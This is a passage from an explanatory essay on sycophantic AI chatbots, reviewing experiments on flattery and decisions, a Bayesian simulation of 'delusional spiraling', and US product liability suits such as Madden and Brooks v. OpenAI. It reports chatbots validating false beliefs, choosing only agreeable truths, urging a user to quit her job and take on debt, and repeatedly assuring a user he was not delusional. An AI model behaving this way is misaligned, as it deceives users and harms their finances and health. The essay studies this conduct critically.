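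Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help, some after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one also instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was plainly sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the way the person was already leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. If people took this at face value, they should have moved further in that direction. To find out, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards opposite choices, such as giving a stranger a substantial sum or giving little or nothing. They called the more generous kind of choice "up" and the other "down", did the same for every task, and calculated:

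change in the gap = effect of the chat on people leaning up − effect of the chat on people leaning down

On average, three minutes with a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their first inclination. Among people leaning up, the chat lowered choices by 0.113 standard deviations, and among people leaning down, it raised them by 0.103. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by 0.216 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 without a chat.

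Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The most likely reason it didn't is that its less welcome remarks contained information people had overlooked. When one participant was leaning towards committing to many paid counting jobs, the chatbot agreed that this could boost their earnings, but warned them not to overcommit because repetitive work can feel longer than expected. The would-be bookkeeper could benefit in the same way from a reply that praised the plan but also mentioned the missing customers.

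Moving away from a first inclination can be a mistake, because the inclination may have been right. But in tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary chat, so on average they changed their minds for the better.

The chatbot with the extra instruction raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and people's choices ended up about where they would have been without any chat. The added flattery cancelled out the benefit of the information. People became more certain that they had made the best choice after either kind of chat. The more sycophantic chatbot increased their certainty more, although it seemed to improve their accuracy less. If that pattern holds elsewhere, flattery could leave people overconfident without changing what they decide.

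Other experiments have looked at confidence more directly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 557 people to solve a puzzle by discovering a hidden rule. The researchers predicted that feedback confirming people's guesses would make them more confident. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the work as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. They also describe a study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes, but chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them.

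Conlon and Schwardmann also found that participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. This need not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared approval with disapproval of people's own behaviour. People may prefer approval to disapproval without wanting more of it than an ordinary chatbot already provides.

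The experiment is good evidence that a sycophantic chatbot doesn't always make decisions worse, but it is weaker evidence about life plans. Participants usually had only a few dollars at stake and had formed their leanings moments earlier. Someone who has wanted to start a business for years may give the praise more weight. The chatbot also received a fair description of each task, whereas users normally decide what to tell it. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery might have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity.

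### Whether people act on the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 participants. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it.

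The figure is less dramatic than it looks, since 59.5% of people who had talked about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions. People who had talked about careers were less likely to follow the advice (64.8%) than those who had talked about health (73.0%). More than 60% reported following advice even when an AI grader classed it as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was.

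Most of this advice was probably sound. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to catch harmful replies before anyone saw them, and on review only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Users therefore weren't necessarily careless to follow the advice, even on serious matters. But they didn't seem to become more cautious as the stakes rose, which suggests that many would also act on bad advice.

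The trial provides little evidence about flattery itself. Overall, there was no clear link between how sycophantic the chatbot was and whether people followed its advice. When the researchers broke sycophancy into parts, they found that people more often followed advice that came with flattery. But they hadn't planned this analysis, and people who invite compliments may also be more inclined to follow a chatbot's advice. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the rate at which people followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This is better evidence of a cause than the flattery result, because the researchers decided at random which chatbots received the information. Personalisation matters because a stored profile can make a chatbot both more agreeable and more persuasive.

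All these figures rely on what people said they had done. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) measured a decision with real money and got a different result. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would donate to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to donate.

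A donation is a simple choice that most people can make without advice, so it may have been unusually hard to influence. People also seem to notice when advice is poorly justified. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly. Anthropic found that 22% of people who sought guidance from Claude mentioned that they had looked for help elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals, and others may have done so without mentioning it.

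### Advice about money and new businesses

Studies of financial advice usually test whether the advice is good, not whether it flatters. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for invented investors of three ages with three attitudes to risk. They sent each request to each chatbot ten times. The recommended portfolios carried extra risk in five ways. They leaned towards American companies, concentrated on a few industries, followed recent trends, included too many actively managed investments and cost more in fees. Instructions meant to correct these biases only partly worked.

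The researchers trace the problem to training data, in which American technology companies appear far more often than their share of the world economy would justify. A chatbot could give this advice to someone who had expressed no opinion, so the results are not evidence of sycophancy. The models are also old (ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5), and no actual investor followed the recommendations.

Later research is more favourable. In a study described in MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, Taha Choukhmane and colleagues found that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving, spending and investing recommended in standard economic models. Stanford's business school adds that the quality of the advice varied substantially with how people worded their questions. Some of the errors were pessimistic. MIT Sloan reports that the models' advice to people who had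 lost their jobs called for overly sharp spending cuts, even when they had savings. A chatbot might encourage the would-be bookkeeper to resign, then suggest cutting spending too far while living on the $60,000.

Flattery is a particular concern for entrepreneurs, who often have to act before anyone can know whether an idea will work. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research, describes a study in which founders' beliefs about their ventures shaped how they used AI, and the AI's replies then reinforced those beliefs. The review suggests that repeated affirmation could make founders overconfident and less attentive to evidence against their plans. This is plausible, but the review supports it partly with experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which concerned personal conflicts. Extra confidence also isn't always harmful, since it may help founders win over customers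 and investors.

*Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025, gives some idea of how often chatbots seriously mislead people about such matters. Researchers used Claude to look for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs or with value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a person deciding whether to quit a job comes away with mistaken ideas about their suitability for other work.

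About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to create false beliefs, most often through sycophantic validation. Milder cases occurred in about one in 60. Disempowerment potential appeared in about 1.2% of conversations about business and finance and less than 1% of those about education and careers, compared with about 9.5% of those about relationships and lifestyle. This is consistent with Anthropic's later study, which found lower rates of flattery outside relationships, though Anthropic produced both studies.

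Signs that someone had acted as a result were rarer still, appearing in less than about 0.1% of conversations about business, finance, education or careers. The true rate could be higher, because a conversation wouldn't usually show that someone resigned a month later. The researchers also looked closely at about 50 cases, from all subjects, in which people seemed to have acted on false beliefs. Some lost money, but most had come to believe in conspiracy theories or other elaborate distortions, which is very different from being too hopeful about a bookkeeping business.

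Users' ratings are an unreliable measure of such harm. People who seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts gave those conversations a thumbs-up less often than average, and many who had sent messages drafted by Claude said they regretted it. But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. A would-be bookkeeper who still thought the plan was brilliant, for example, would have no reason to give a low rating.

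### From praise to a measured loss

Few studies follow a person from unearned praise to a decision to a measured loss. Lawsuits can't show how often flattery ends badly, because people rarely sue over advice that turned out well. Counting failed businesses whose founders used a chatbot would not help much either, because many new businesses fail anyway, and optimistic founders may both seek more praise and take bigger risks.

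To measure how flattery affects decisions, researchers would need to give similar people either a flattering or a candid chatbot and follow them for a year or more. Even if flattery changed the decisions of many people across the public, the effect could be hard to detect. Suppose 20% of people with a candid chatbot quit their jobs, and flattery raised this to 22%. A study would need roughly 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need many more to estimate how much money the additional people lost, since some of them would succeed.

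It would also be unethical for researchers to encourage thousands of people to leave their jobs for no good reason. Luettgau and colleagues did not vary the stakes of the advice in their trial, partly because doing so would have been ethically very challenging. A safer design would give one group the chatbot they would have used anyway and the other a more candid version, so that nobody received worse advice than usual.

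AI companies are in the best position to run such a trial. They already run A/B tests, and could ask willing users months later whether they had changed jobs or started a business, and how it had gone. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude. Interviews would reveal regrets and losses that don't appear in chat transcripts, but people can't reliably say what they would have done if the chatbot had answered differently. To estimate that, the company would also have to interview users of a more candid version.

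## Whether believing the flattery is gullible

A would-be bookkeeper who quits their job because a chatbot called their plan brilliant can look gullible. Being gullible means believing something more readily than the available evidence warrants. A traveller who misses a train because the station clock was slow was wrong about the time but not gullible, because they had good reason to trust the clock. Whether the bookkeeper is gullible therefore depends on what they could know about the chatbot, as well as on what it told them about the plan.

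### How much praise is worth

Suppose the would-be bookkeeper thinks the plan has a 30% chance of being good, then asks an honest but fallible adviser who praises 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Of 1,000 such plans, 300 would be good and 700 bad, and the adviser would praise 240 of the good ones and 140 of the bad ones. Since 240 of the 380 praised plans are good, praise should raise the bookkeeper's estimate to about 63%.

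A flatterer praises 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones. Of the same 1,000 plans, this adviser would praise 285 good ones and 630 bad ones, so praise should raise the chance only to about 31%. Both calculations use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

chance that a praised plan is good = (chance that a plan is good × share of good plans praised) ÷ share of all plans praised

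Most users don't know whether their adviser is a flatterer. A user who thinks there is a 50% chance that it is should expect praise for 87.5% of good plans and 55% of bad ones, so praise should raise their estimate of the chance that their plan is good to about 41%. Because flatterers give more praise, it should also raise their estimate of the chance that the adviser is a flatterer from 50% to about 71%.

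If the chatbot does flatter users, this user is still about nine points too hopeful, even after reasoning perfectly. The error comes from not knowing how often the chatbot praises bad plans, which the company can find out much more easily than the user can.

A user who ends up at 63% has assumed that the chatbot is honest. That may be reasonable for someone who has never heard that chatbots flatter, but not for someone who has watched this one praise everything. Either user would be gullible to become 90% sure, because even an honest adviser's praise would not justify so much confidence. Asking repeatedly makes this mistake easy. Someone who asks three times and counts each compliment as a fresh opinion from an honest adviser would reach 96%, although the chatbot has only repeated itself.

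### How a rational user can be misled

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Washington, simulated much longer exchanges of this kind between a chatbot and a user who always applies Bayes' rule correctly. They use "delusional spiraling" to mean that a user grows more and more confident in a false belief as the conversation continues.

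The conversation concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to their confidence. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply contains whatever would most strengthen the view the user has just stated, even if it is false.
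4. The user revises their belief.

The user starts at 50% and assumes every reply is impartial. Each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5, so the user will be 99% sure of the false answer after seeing 12 more reports for it than against it. If a few early reports favour the false answer by chance, the user states that answer more often, a sycophantic chatbot gives more support for it, and the user becomes more confident in it.

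Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users very rarely became 99% sure of the false answer when every reply was impartial, but half of them did when every reply was sycophantic, because those replies carried no information about the truth. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became that sure of the false answer significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made random claims, unrelated to the user's view, also misled some users, but fewer.

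The researchers then barred the chatbot from saying anything false. Spirals became rarer, but they still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could choose which truths to report. When the user states the false answer, an impartial chatbot will report evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever either of its two pieces of evidence supports that answer, which happens 64% of the time. With ten pieces, the figure would be over 99%. There are many encouraging truths about a business plan, such as that restaurants need bookkeepers, and a chatbot can report those without mentioning the lack of customers.

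Warning the user helped more, making spirals much rarer. The warned user knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to work out during the conversation how often it was being sycophantic. Spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, the user soon noticed the constant agreement and stopped relying on the chatbot. Combining the two safeguards did not eliminate the problem either. A truthful sycophant misled warned users more often than one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

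A user who knows that a chatbot flatters can still be misled by it. Chandra and colleagues compare the user to a judge facing a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather and present. The judge can know the prosecutor's strategy and draw the right conclusion on average, yet still convict more often as a result. But the rules of probability limit how often this can happen. Averaged over all levels of sycophancy, a user who understands the chatbot this well can become 99% sure of the false answer in at most about 1% of conversations. The researchers point out that even a tiny rate would affect many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

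The simulation shows that a person can reason well from their assumptions and still be misled. It is a weaker defence of the unsuspecting user, whose assumption is questionable. That user sees up to 100 replies, most of which may agree with whatever they have just said, and never wonders why. A real person who did that would be gullible, because they would be ignoring available evidence.

### What the simulation leaves out

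A formal model can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens to real people. The simulated user learns only from the chatbot, while the would-be bookkeeper can also check a bank balance, ask friends and make phone calls. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist sycophancy, but that limit applies only to people who have no information besides the chatbot's messages. Someone who calls a restaurant could do better than the ideal user, and so could someone who stubbornly ignores the chatbot.

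An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* found part of the predicted pattern. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had three rounds to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. If someone guessed "increases by two", a chatbot could confirm the guess by offering 8, 10 and 12, which fit both rules and so can't show which one is right. Only 5.9% of people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. However, participants could check their guesses only through the chatbot.

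In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment, by contrast, talking to a mildly sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their first inclination. The effect was larger among people who used AI at least once a week. Perhaps people learn to discount a chatbot's enthusiasm, as an employer discounts top marks from a school that gives them to everyone. But people who named flattery as a drawback of AI did not respond significantly differently from the rest, so something other than awareness of flattery may explain the larger effect among frequent users.

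### Whether people notice

Most tests of sycophancy score a chatbot's replies without measuring whether people would notice the flattery. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that none of the measurement methods they reviewed tested how people perceive sycophancy. A few experiments have tested this directly, and in some of them people were far from gullible.

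In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version designed to agree with whatever they guessed. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. In the standard group, 94% used the chatbot and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% in the flattered group.

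Even the 58% may overstate how much people trusted the flattering version. Following it usually meant keeping their own guess, and many who did so distrusted it. Of 16 people who followed it throughout without learning the correct answers, 15 said its replies were neither reliable nor accurate. But the flattered participants' ratings of their trust in AI fell significantly only if Carro had shown them the correct answers, which nobody can do for the would-be bookkeeper before they resign. Carro also acknowledges that the flattery was highly exaggerated, which would have made it easier to spot.

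People notice exaggerated flattery outside the laboratory, as the mockery of ChatGPT's April 2025 update showed. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, people complained about replies that opened with "Beautiful" or "Perfect", and about a chatbot that reversed its answer when they reworded the question. Others recognised undeserved praise because they already knew how good their own work was. But people who never notice flattery don't write posts about it, so these discussions can't be used to estimate what share of users are fooled.

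Plain agreement is harder to spot than compliments. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people used a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either shifted its position towards theirs or kept its own. Shifting made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced people's trust in it, but made the neutral one seem more authentic and increased their trust. The would-be bookkeeper might recognise "brilliant" as flattery but be persuaded by a calm paragraph that accepts every assumption in the plan.

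*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested how well people notice this quieter kind of sycophancy. Twenty-four undergraduates each tried to improve two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a chatbot that corrected mistakes. Students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a repaired one with the corrective chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

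When the researchers asked afterwards whether the chatbots had differed, only seven students described anything like sycophancy, and half had noticed no difference. Many blamed themselves, believing they had asked poor questions. Students who used chatbots often were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, but it did less damage to their judgement of what was wrong with the program. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that regular users fared better, with no sign that awareness was the reason. The sample was small, though, and the corrective chatbot was probably more corrective than any ordinary product, so the study may exaggerate the gap in performance.

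People can also distrust the wrong chatbot. Naveed and Fain asked participants who had discussed policy questions with a chatbot to rate their trust in it out of five. The version told to put accuracy first averaged 3.73, and the ordinary version averaged 4.26. A third version, told to agree even at the expense of accuracy, had a score that was not significantly different from the ordinary version's, although in separate tests it gave the right answer only 8.7% of the time after repeated challenges. Participants could not see those test results, and a conversation about the four-day week gave them little chance to learn which version was more reliable.

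### Whether warnings and training help

If users can't reliably notice flattery, a company could warn them about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). In the study, 2,610 people each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, which made no detectable difference, much as Cheng and colleagues had found earlier. A third saw a banner that added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." For a fourth group, the banner also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

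Both specific warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective. Neither reliably changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. So people seem to have accepted that the chatbot might be flattering them, but not to have applied this to what it had just told them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which the warnings did not reduce. They also cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere.

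The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The results were compatible with either specific warning reducing people's belief that they were in the right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so a modest benefit is still possible. The experiment also studied quarrels rather than business plans.

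Training has had mixed results too. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then with GPT-4o. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Some then learned specific defences, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a question and asking for criticism and evidence, while the rest learned general tips for writing prompts.

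After the specific training, the chatbot was much less likely to rank a user's mistaken choices in the same positions as the user had. But those mistakes were just as likely to appear somewhere in its advice, and people's final rankings were no better than the other group's. Sixty people is too few to rule out a useful improvement. Because both groups had heard about sycophancy, the study also can't show whether simply knowing about it helps.

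In more serious cases, suspecting flattery has not always protected users. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions continued to deepen. Their experiences show that a person can recognise flattery in general and still believe a particular piece of it.

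### What care a user owes

It would be unfair to expect users to work out how often a chatbot flatters people, or to blame them for missing flattery that most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment also missed. But it is fair to expect them not to treat praise from an adviser they know little about as strong evidence, and to check before they take a big risk, which they can do without detecting any flattery.

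Suppose the would-be bookkeeper wrongly takes the chatbot for an honest adviser and gives the plan a 63% chance of being good. If a bad plan would cost them the whole $60,000, the remaining 37% chance means an expected loss of about $22,000, which easily justifies an afternoon of calls to restaurants. Even the user who counted three compliments as independent opinions, and became 96% sure, would face an expected loss of about $2,100. Flattery made both users too hopeful, but the calls would still be worth making for either of them.

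Whether a user was careless therefore depends on whether they called potential customers to check the plan, not on whether it was reasonable to believe the praise given what they knew about the chatbot. This standard should be less demanding when checking is difficult. A restaurant owner can say in five minutes whether they want a bookkeeper, but someone who has invented a new kind of product may have no customers to ask and nobody qualified to consult. They have to rely more on whatever advice they can get, and are less to blame if it turns out to be flattery.

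A clear warning raises the standard expected of the user, even if it does little to weaken the flattery's effect. Ibrahim and colleagues measured what people believed and intended, not whether they sought a second opinion. A banner that told people to speak to potential customers before leaving a job might work better than one that described sycophancy, though nobody seems to have tested this. A user who saw such a banner and still called no one would have little excuse, because they could have called even if they believed the praise.

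## How the law divides fault between maker and user

A court would ask what kind of loss the would-be bookkeeper had suffered before it asked whether they had been gullible. US product liability law developed around things like exploding bottles and faulty car parts, and someone who has lost only money usually can't use it. Its tests are still relevant because people in California are relying on them in claims that ChatGPT's flattery made them ill and lost them money.

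### What counts as a design defect

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, as opposed to a mistake in making one item. Claims about design defects are often "strict", meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove the company was careless. The rules vary by state. In California, where OpenAI is based, the state Supreme Court set out two alternative tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

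Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The would-be bookkeeper could argue that ordinary people expect an adviser to mention that a business has no customers. The company could reply that ordinary people now know chatbots flatter. Oddly, that argument would give a company a better defence if its product's fault was notorious than if it came as a surprise. California courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Ordinary people can tell when a reply is one-sided, but a judge might decide that the training behind it is too technical for the test.

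Under the risk-benefit test, the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and how much less useful the product would have been. Many other states instead require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design.

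That can be difficult when nobody programmed the reply. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words. But a plaintiff could compare whole models instead of explaining one sentence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found large differences between models, which shows that less flattering designs exist. In strict liability cases, California also lets plaintiffs use a company's later improvements as evidence of a defect, so OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update could count against it.

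The company would argue that a less flattering chatbot may be worse in other ways, such as being slower to accept good evidence. The law professor Robin Feldman told Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that a court will balance an alleged defect against the effect of fixing it. In the bookkeeping case, the fix would be to add a sentence about finding customers, and the user would lose nothing they would want to keep.

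The would-be bookkeeper would still have to prove that they would have stayed in their job if the chatbot had replied candidly. They had wanted to run a business for as long as they could remember, so a jury might conclude that they would have resigned anyway. The company could also cite Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a mildly sycophantic chatbot moved people, on average, away from their first inclination.

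### Warnings and disclaimers

A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger it knew or should have known about, unless the danger is obvious. No large developer could now claim to be unaware of sycophancy, and a notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" doesn't mention it.

The harder part of a failure-to-warn claim is showing that a better warning would have prevented the loss. A company could argue that it wouldn't have, citing the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues in which warnings did not reliably weaken flattery's influence. But the same result would help a plaintiff who claims the design was defective, because if warnings don't work, the company can't offer one as a substitute for a safer design.

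Disclaimers are a separate defence, based on the company's contract with the user. In the terms of use it published in December 2024, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. It also capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees the user had paid over the previous 12 months. If a court enforced that cap, a user who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $60,000.

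US courts generally refuse to let a manufacturer use a disclaimer to escape strict liability for a consumer's injuries, but they are more willing to enforce disclaimers when the loss is only financial. California also forbids companies to use a contract to avoid responsibility for their own fraud or wilful harm. Even an unenforceable disclaimer can help a company by making the user's reliance look unreasonable. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in radio host Mark Walters's defamation case, partly because ChatGPT had warned that its answers might be wrong.

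### Misuse and comparative fault

Misuse is a good defence only when the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI has accused Adam Raine of misusing ChatGPT, but it could hardly make that accusation against someone who asked for career advice. A company can foresee that users will leave out awkward facts or argue with unwelcome answers, since Anthropic trains its models on invented conversations in which users do both.

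Comparative fault is a more promising defence in the bookkeeping case. It divides damages according to each party's share of the blame, and the result depends heavily on the state. Suppose a court could award the whole $60,000 for the company's negligence, meaning its failure to take reasonable care:

| Rule | User 40% to blame | User 60% to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The court subtracts the user's share (California) | $36,000 | $24,000 |
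| The same, but a user who is more than half to blame gets nothing (Texas) | $36,000 | $0 |
| A user who is at all to blame gets nothing (Virginia) | $0 | $0 |

California reduces a user's damages by the user's share of the fault, even in strict liability cases. A jury might well find that someone who quit their job without calling a single restaurant was mostly to blame, but the company would still owe part of the damages.

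Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies from defending themselves by saying that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. If a chatbot calls a user's plan "brilliant" and tells them to "resign", the company can't use the defense that nobody there chose those words. It can still dispute causation or blame the user.

### Madden v. OpenAI

Hannah Madden's lawsuit resembles the bookkeeping example but differs in severity. According to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025), Madden, an account manager at a technology company, began using ChatGPT for work in 2024 and was asking it about spirituality by June 2025. She alleges that it impersonated divine beings and urged her to quit her job, which she did. When she fell into debt, it allegedly told her, "You're not in deficit. You're in realignment."

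In Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Madden's lawyers allege that ChatGPT convinced her that she was not human, encouraged her to overdraw her bank account and use up her credit cards, and told her that divine forces would wipe out the debt. She was eventually committed to psychiatric care against her will and was deeply in debt when she came out. She is suing for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and for breach of California's Unfair Competition Law.

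If Madden proves these allegations, the consumer expectations test would favor her, since users don't expect office software to tell them to run up debts because God will pay. She also alleges a psychiatric illness, so her lawyers can present the lost salary and the debts as consequences of an injury. If she had resigned on equally bad advice without becoming ill, most of her claims would face the same obstacle as the would-be bookkeeper's. But courts have traditionally been warier of psychological injuries than of physical ones, so the illness doesn't guarantee that she can recover the money.

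The main dispute over her share of the fault will probably be whether ChatGPT caused her delusions. If it did, a jury is unlikely to blame her much for what she did under their influence. If she was already becoming ill and ChatGPT merely went along with her, OpenAI's share would be smaller, though a design that reinforces delusions could still be defective.

Madden's suit was one of seven filed on the same day in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". OpenAI called the situations heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. It added that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and direct people towards help.

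### Brooks v. OpenAI

Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, brought another of the seven suits. His is closer to sycophancy about ideas, because ChatGPT allegedly flattered his own work. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, Brooks says that he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in May 2025 and then discussed his own ideas about numbers. ChatGPT allegedly called his theory "revolutionary", named it "chronoarithmics" and told him the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments. Within a week, he says, it also urged him to buy a subscription, and he did.

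Brooks says he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks and that it reassured him each time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it allegedly replied, "Not even remotely crazy." He says he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and contacted agencies including the US National Security Agency about the supposed danger. He finally described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero.

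OpenAI could use these facts to argue comparative fault. Brooks's brother had told him that he seemed manic, and a single question to another chatbot helped to end an episode that had lasted weeks. But someone who asks 50 times whether he is wrong is trying to be careful. Brooks's mistake was to keep asking ChatGPT, the source he doubted, and he alleges that nothing warned him it was prone to flattery.

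Gemini's answer doesn't prove that a safer design was available, because Gemini started fresh from a summary, while ChatGPT was continuing a conversation full of its own earlier praise. A new ChatGPT conversation might also have rejected the theory. Brooks would have a stronger case if his lawyers gave the same long conversation to several models.

Brooks has better evidence that OpenAI could have detected the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, used the company's own classifiers (programs that label text) to check one of Brooks's conversations. They flagged 83% of more than 200 replies for "over-validation". This suggests that OpenAI had a way to find conversations like this one, though the rate varied between conversations and Adler's analysis doesn't show how often the classifiers would flag harmless encouragement.

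Brooks's lawyers make a weaker argument when they cite research on sycophancy as "OpenAI's own". The findings they quote come from Cheng and colleagues, who did not work for OpenAI. Unlike a company's own research, an outside study shows only what the company could have learned, not what it knew.

The complaint also alleges that an OpenAI support agent replied to Brooks by email that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". Jurors might find that persuasive, but a sympathetic email doesn't settle whether the product was legally defective.

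Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists the same legal claims as Madden's and emphasises the damage to Brooks's reputation. Like Madden, he alleges a mental health crisis as well as financial losses. Someone who spent a month's income promoting a worthless theory but stayed well would have a much weaker case.

### The coordinated California cases

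In the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* in San Francisco Superior Court, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 3 February 2026 to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including Madden's and Brooks's. Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions while each person keeps a separate claim. OpenAI supported the request, and the plaintiffs in two cases opposed it. Murphy paused all the suits until a judge could take charge of them. The plaintiffs had listed "heightened sycophancy" among ChatGPT's alleged design defects, along with its memory and humanlike manner.

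Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported on 1 December that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so strict product liability would not apply. The families argue that it is a product and that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects.

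Some newer complaints include a claim that does not depend on calling ChatGPT a product. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds "negligent undertaking", which means taking on a task that protects another person and doing it carelessly. Lange bases a company's fiduciary duties on a similar idea. But negligent undertaking traditionally covers physical harm, so it would not help the would-be bookkeeper.

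### Product, service or speech

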